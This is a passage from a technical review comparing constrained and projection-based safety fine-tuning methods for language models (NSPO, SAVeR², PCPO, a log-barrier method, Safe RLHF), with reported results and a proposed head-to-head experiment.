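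Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step never makes the safety objective worse, because the projected gradient's inner product with the original is its own squared length (16 in the example), which is never negative. If harmful prompts use only directions that general tasks also use, the product is zero and the model learns nothing about safety. The proof that general abilities survive assumes plain gradient steps. An optimizer such as Adam rescales every entry separately, which can move the step back into protected directions.

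The projection is fast. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, it takes about as much arithmetic as training that matrix on 1,400 more tokens. Niu and colleagues report that their method made two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, safer than earlier methods did, with almost no loss on seven tests of general ability.

In their tests, Safe RLHF made Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, less safe on all seven safety benchmarks. The rate of successful attacks rose from 7.5% to 41.3% on one benchmark and from 1.4% to 14.4% on another. The model probably started well under the cost limit, where the multiplier shrinks and training mostly optimizes for helpfulness. Any method that enforces a limit on average cost would allow the same decline in safety.

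Niu and colleagues, unusually, give a reason for not using the earlier constrained methods they cite, including CPO. They write that such methods suit problems with manageable numbers of states and actions, and require prohibitive computation on a language model. This is a reasonable objection to CPO's Fisher matrix, but it doesn't rule out projection, which their own method uses.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, use a simpler projection. They train models that reason step by step before answering, and they work on safety and reasoning together. Write $g_s$ and $g_r$ for the directions that most improve safety and reasoning. SAVeR² looks for the vector closest to $g_s$ that doesn't work against $g_r$:

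$$\min_{\tilde g}\;\|\tilde g-g_s\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle\tilde g,g_r\rangle\ge0,$$

and the solution is

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

If $g_s=(-1,1)$ and $g_r=(1,0)$, the inner product is −1, and the projection removes the part of $g_s$ that would have hurt reasoning, leaving (0, 1). If the two directions don't conflict, $g_s$ stays as it is.

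The formula protects reasoning only to first order, so small losses can build up over many updates, although Sun and colleagues describe it as eliminating the loss of reasoning ability. They also train on the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety. This preserves more of the safety gradient, but $g_r$ then leaves out the problems on which safety training would hurt reasoning most. For models of 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, they report strong safety results without a loss of general reasoning.

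SAVeR² is close to PCPO. When PCPO measures the projection by ordinary distance, its step is

$$x=x_R-\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{b^\top x_R+c}{\|b\|^2}\Big)\,b,$$

where $x_R$ is the reward step, $b$ the cost gradient and $c$ the excess over the limit. If $g_s$ replaces $x_R$, $-g_r$ replaces $b$, and $c$ is zero, this is exactly the SAVeR² formula.

| Method | Trains for | Protects | What the projection removes | Corrects an existing excess |
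|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | Reward | A limit on cost | Enough of the cost gradient to meet the limit | Yes |
| NSPO | Safety | General abilities | Everything in directions that general tasks use | No |
| SAVeR² | Safety | Reasoning | The part that conflicts with reasoning | No |

NSPO and SAVeR² train for safety while protecting capability, the reverse of CPO and PCPO. When the two goals conflict, capability takes priority, and neither method limits how harmful the finished model can be. Developers could swap the roles by using a cost gradient for $b$ and restoring $c$. The SAVeR² runs suggest that the computation would be feasible even for very large models, but the swapped version would depend on a noisy cost gradient from a learned model.

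### The nearest thing to a direct test

Eight searches of arXiv found no run that applied CPO, PCPO, FOCOPS or CUP to a language model with a learned cost model. The searches didn't include CUP by name or cover code repositories, so such a run may exist. They did find a few papers that come close.

*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes a "modified CPO" for language agents, also called CAPO but unrelated to Melo and colleagues' method of that name. The experiment, on a 5-by-5 grid of rooms described in text, uses a simplified version of PPO with a fixed penalty weight of 0.5 instead of a trust region. With the learned constraint, DistilBERT, a small language model, never entered a danger zone but reached the goal safely in only 20% of episodes, compared with 90% with a hand-written constraint.

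*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares its own method with Safe RLHF, PPO and one other method on a language model, but with none from the CPO family. It reports that PPO trained only for helpfulness still beat the starting model on harmlessness 60.7% of the time. If helpfulness and harmlessness often improve together, precise control of the trade-off matters less, but whether they do depends on the starting model. When Niu and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct only for helpfulness, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 37.4%.

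Mohri and colleagues base Safety-GRPO on a projection onto the closest distribution over answers that meets a cost limit. That distribution weights an answer of cost $c$ by $\exp(-\lambda c)$, so they adjust the multiplier $\lambda$ as a Lagrangian method does.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. They want every policy in a run to meet the limit, because people may have to read what those policies write. They use a log barrier, which adds $\eta\log m$ to the reward, where the margin $m$ is how far inside the limit the policy is. The barrier's gradient is $\eta/m$ times the gradient of the margin, so $\eta/m$ acts like a multiplier that grows before the policy reaches the limit. With $\eta=0.1$, this multiplier is 0.1 when the margin is 1, and 2 when the margin is 0.05. The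 method also limits each step so that the margin shrinks by at most half.

The method shifts the model's parameters in random directions, and people compare the responses from before and after each shift. These comparisons take the place of a trained reward or cost model. Chen and colleagues prove that if the run starts from a safe policy and uses enough comparisons, every policy in the run is very likely to stay within the limit.

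They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with simulated judgments based on Safe RLHF's released reward and cost models. They compared it with a Lagrangian method that also estimates gradients from random shifts. Both methods trained an eight-parameter adapter for 300 updates, with three random seeds. Helpfulness started at 2.39.

| Method | Final helpfulness | Policies over the limit | Worst margin |
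|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | 2.74 | 0% | +0.025 |
| Lagrangian | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |

The 43.5% is less serious than it sounds, because the most helpful policy allowed is usually right at the limit, and small random errors would put about half of the policies near it on the wrong side. The worst margin is more serious. Without any limit, the margin fell to about −0.9, so the Lagrangian run at its worst exceeded the limit by more than half as much as training with no limit did.

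But the Lagrangian policies that met the limit had an average helpfulness of 2.86, also higher than the log barrier's final 2.74. Developers who saved policies during the Lagrangian run and released one that passed a safety test would probably have a more helpful model than the log barrier produced. The experiment supports the log barrier only if unsafe policies do harm during training.

The method is also far from practical. Each update used about 524,000 simulated judgments, or 157 million for the whole run. One term in the theoretical number of judgments grows with the fifth power of the parameter count, so going from eight parameters to the 40 million of an ordinary adapter would multiply that term by about $3\times10^{33}$. CPO avoids this problem because it uses ordinary gradients, so the result is weak evidence of how CPO would perform.

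### The missing experiment

A direct test would give every method the same starting model, prompts, reward model, cost model and GPU time. Safe RLHF's released models would be suitable, since several groups have already trained against them. Four methods would be enough:

- PPO-Lagrangian, with the multiplier rule from Safe RLHF.
- PPO-Lagrangian with an added term for the current excess over the limit.
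- CUP.
- A PPO step followed by PCPO's ordinary-distance projection, which works out a new multiplier at every update.

Testing CUP alone would not be enough, because its multiplier lags just as PPO-Lagrangian's does. Testing the last method would show whether a new multiplier at each update helps, and testing the second would show whether a much simpler change works just as well. Yang and colleagues, who developed PCPO, found that its projection worked better with ordinary distance on some robot tasks and with KL divergence on others, so a poor result for the last method would not rule out every projection.

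All four methods should have the same cap on the KL divergence of each update. Otherwise, a method that takes smaller steps could appear to control cost better. Each method should also get equal tuning and several random seeds. One set of runs could start from Alpaca-7B, which is far from safe, and another from a model already under the cost limit, since a per-update constraint has to lower cost in the first case and keep it under the limit in the second.

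After every update, the researchers would measure the cost of fresh responses not used in training. With the spread of 16.7 from the C-DPO tests, 1,000 responses would give the average cost to within about 0.5. People would then label responses from finished models that are about equally helpful. If the projection kept the cost closer to the limit during training but the finished models were equally safe, enforcing the limit at every update would matter only where unsafe policies can do harm before training ends.

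The test would take 40 runs, covering four methods, two starting models and five seeds. If each run took four hours on four GPUs, as Melo and colleagues' runs did, the total would be 640 GPU-hours. Running the extra models, tuning, measuring cost and paying annotators would add to this, but a university group could probably afford it.
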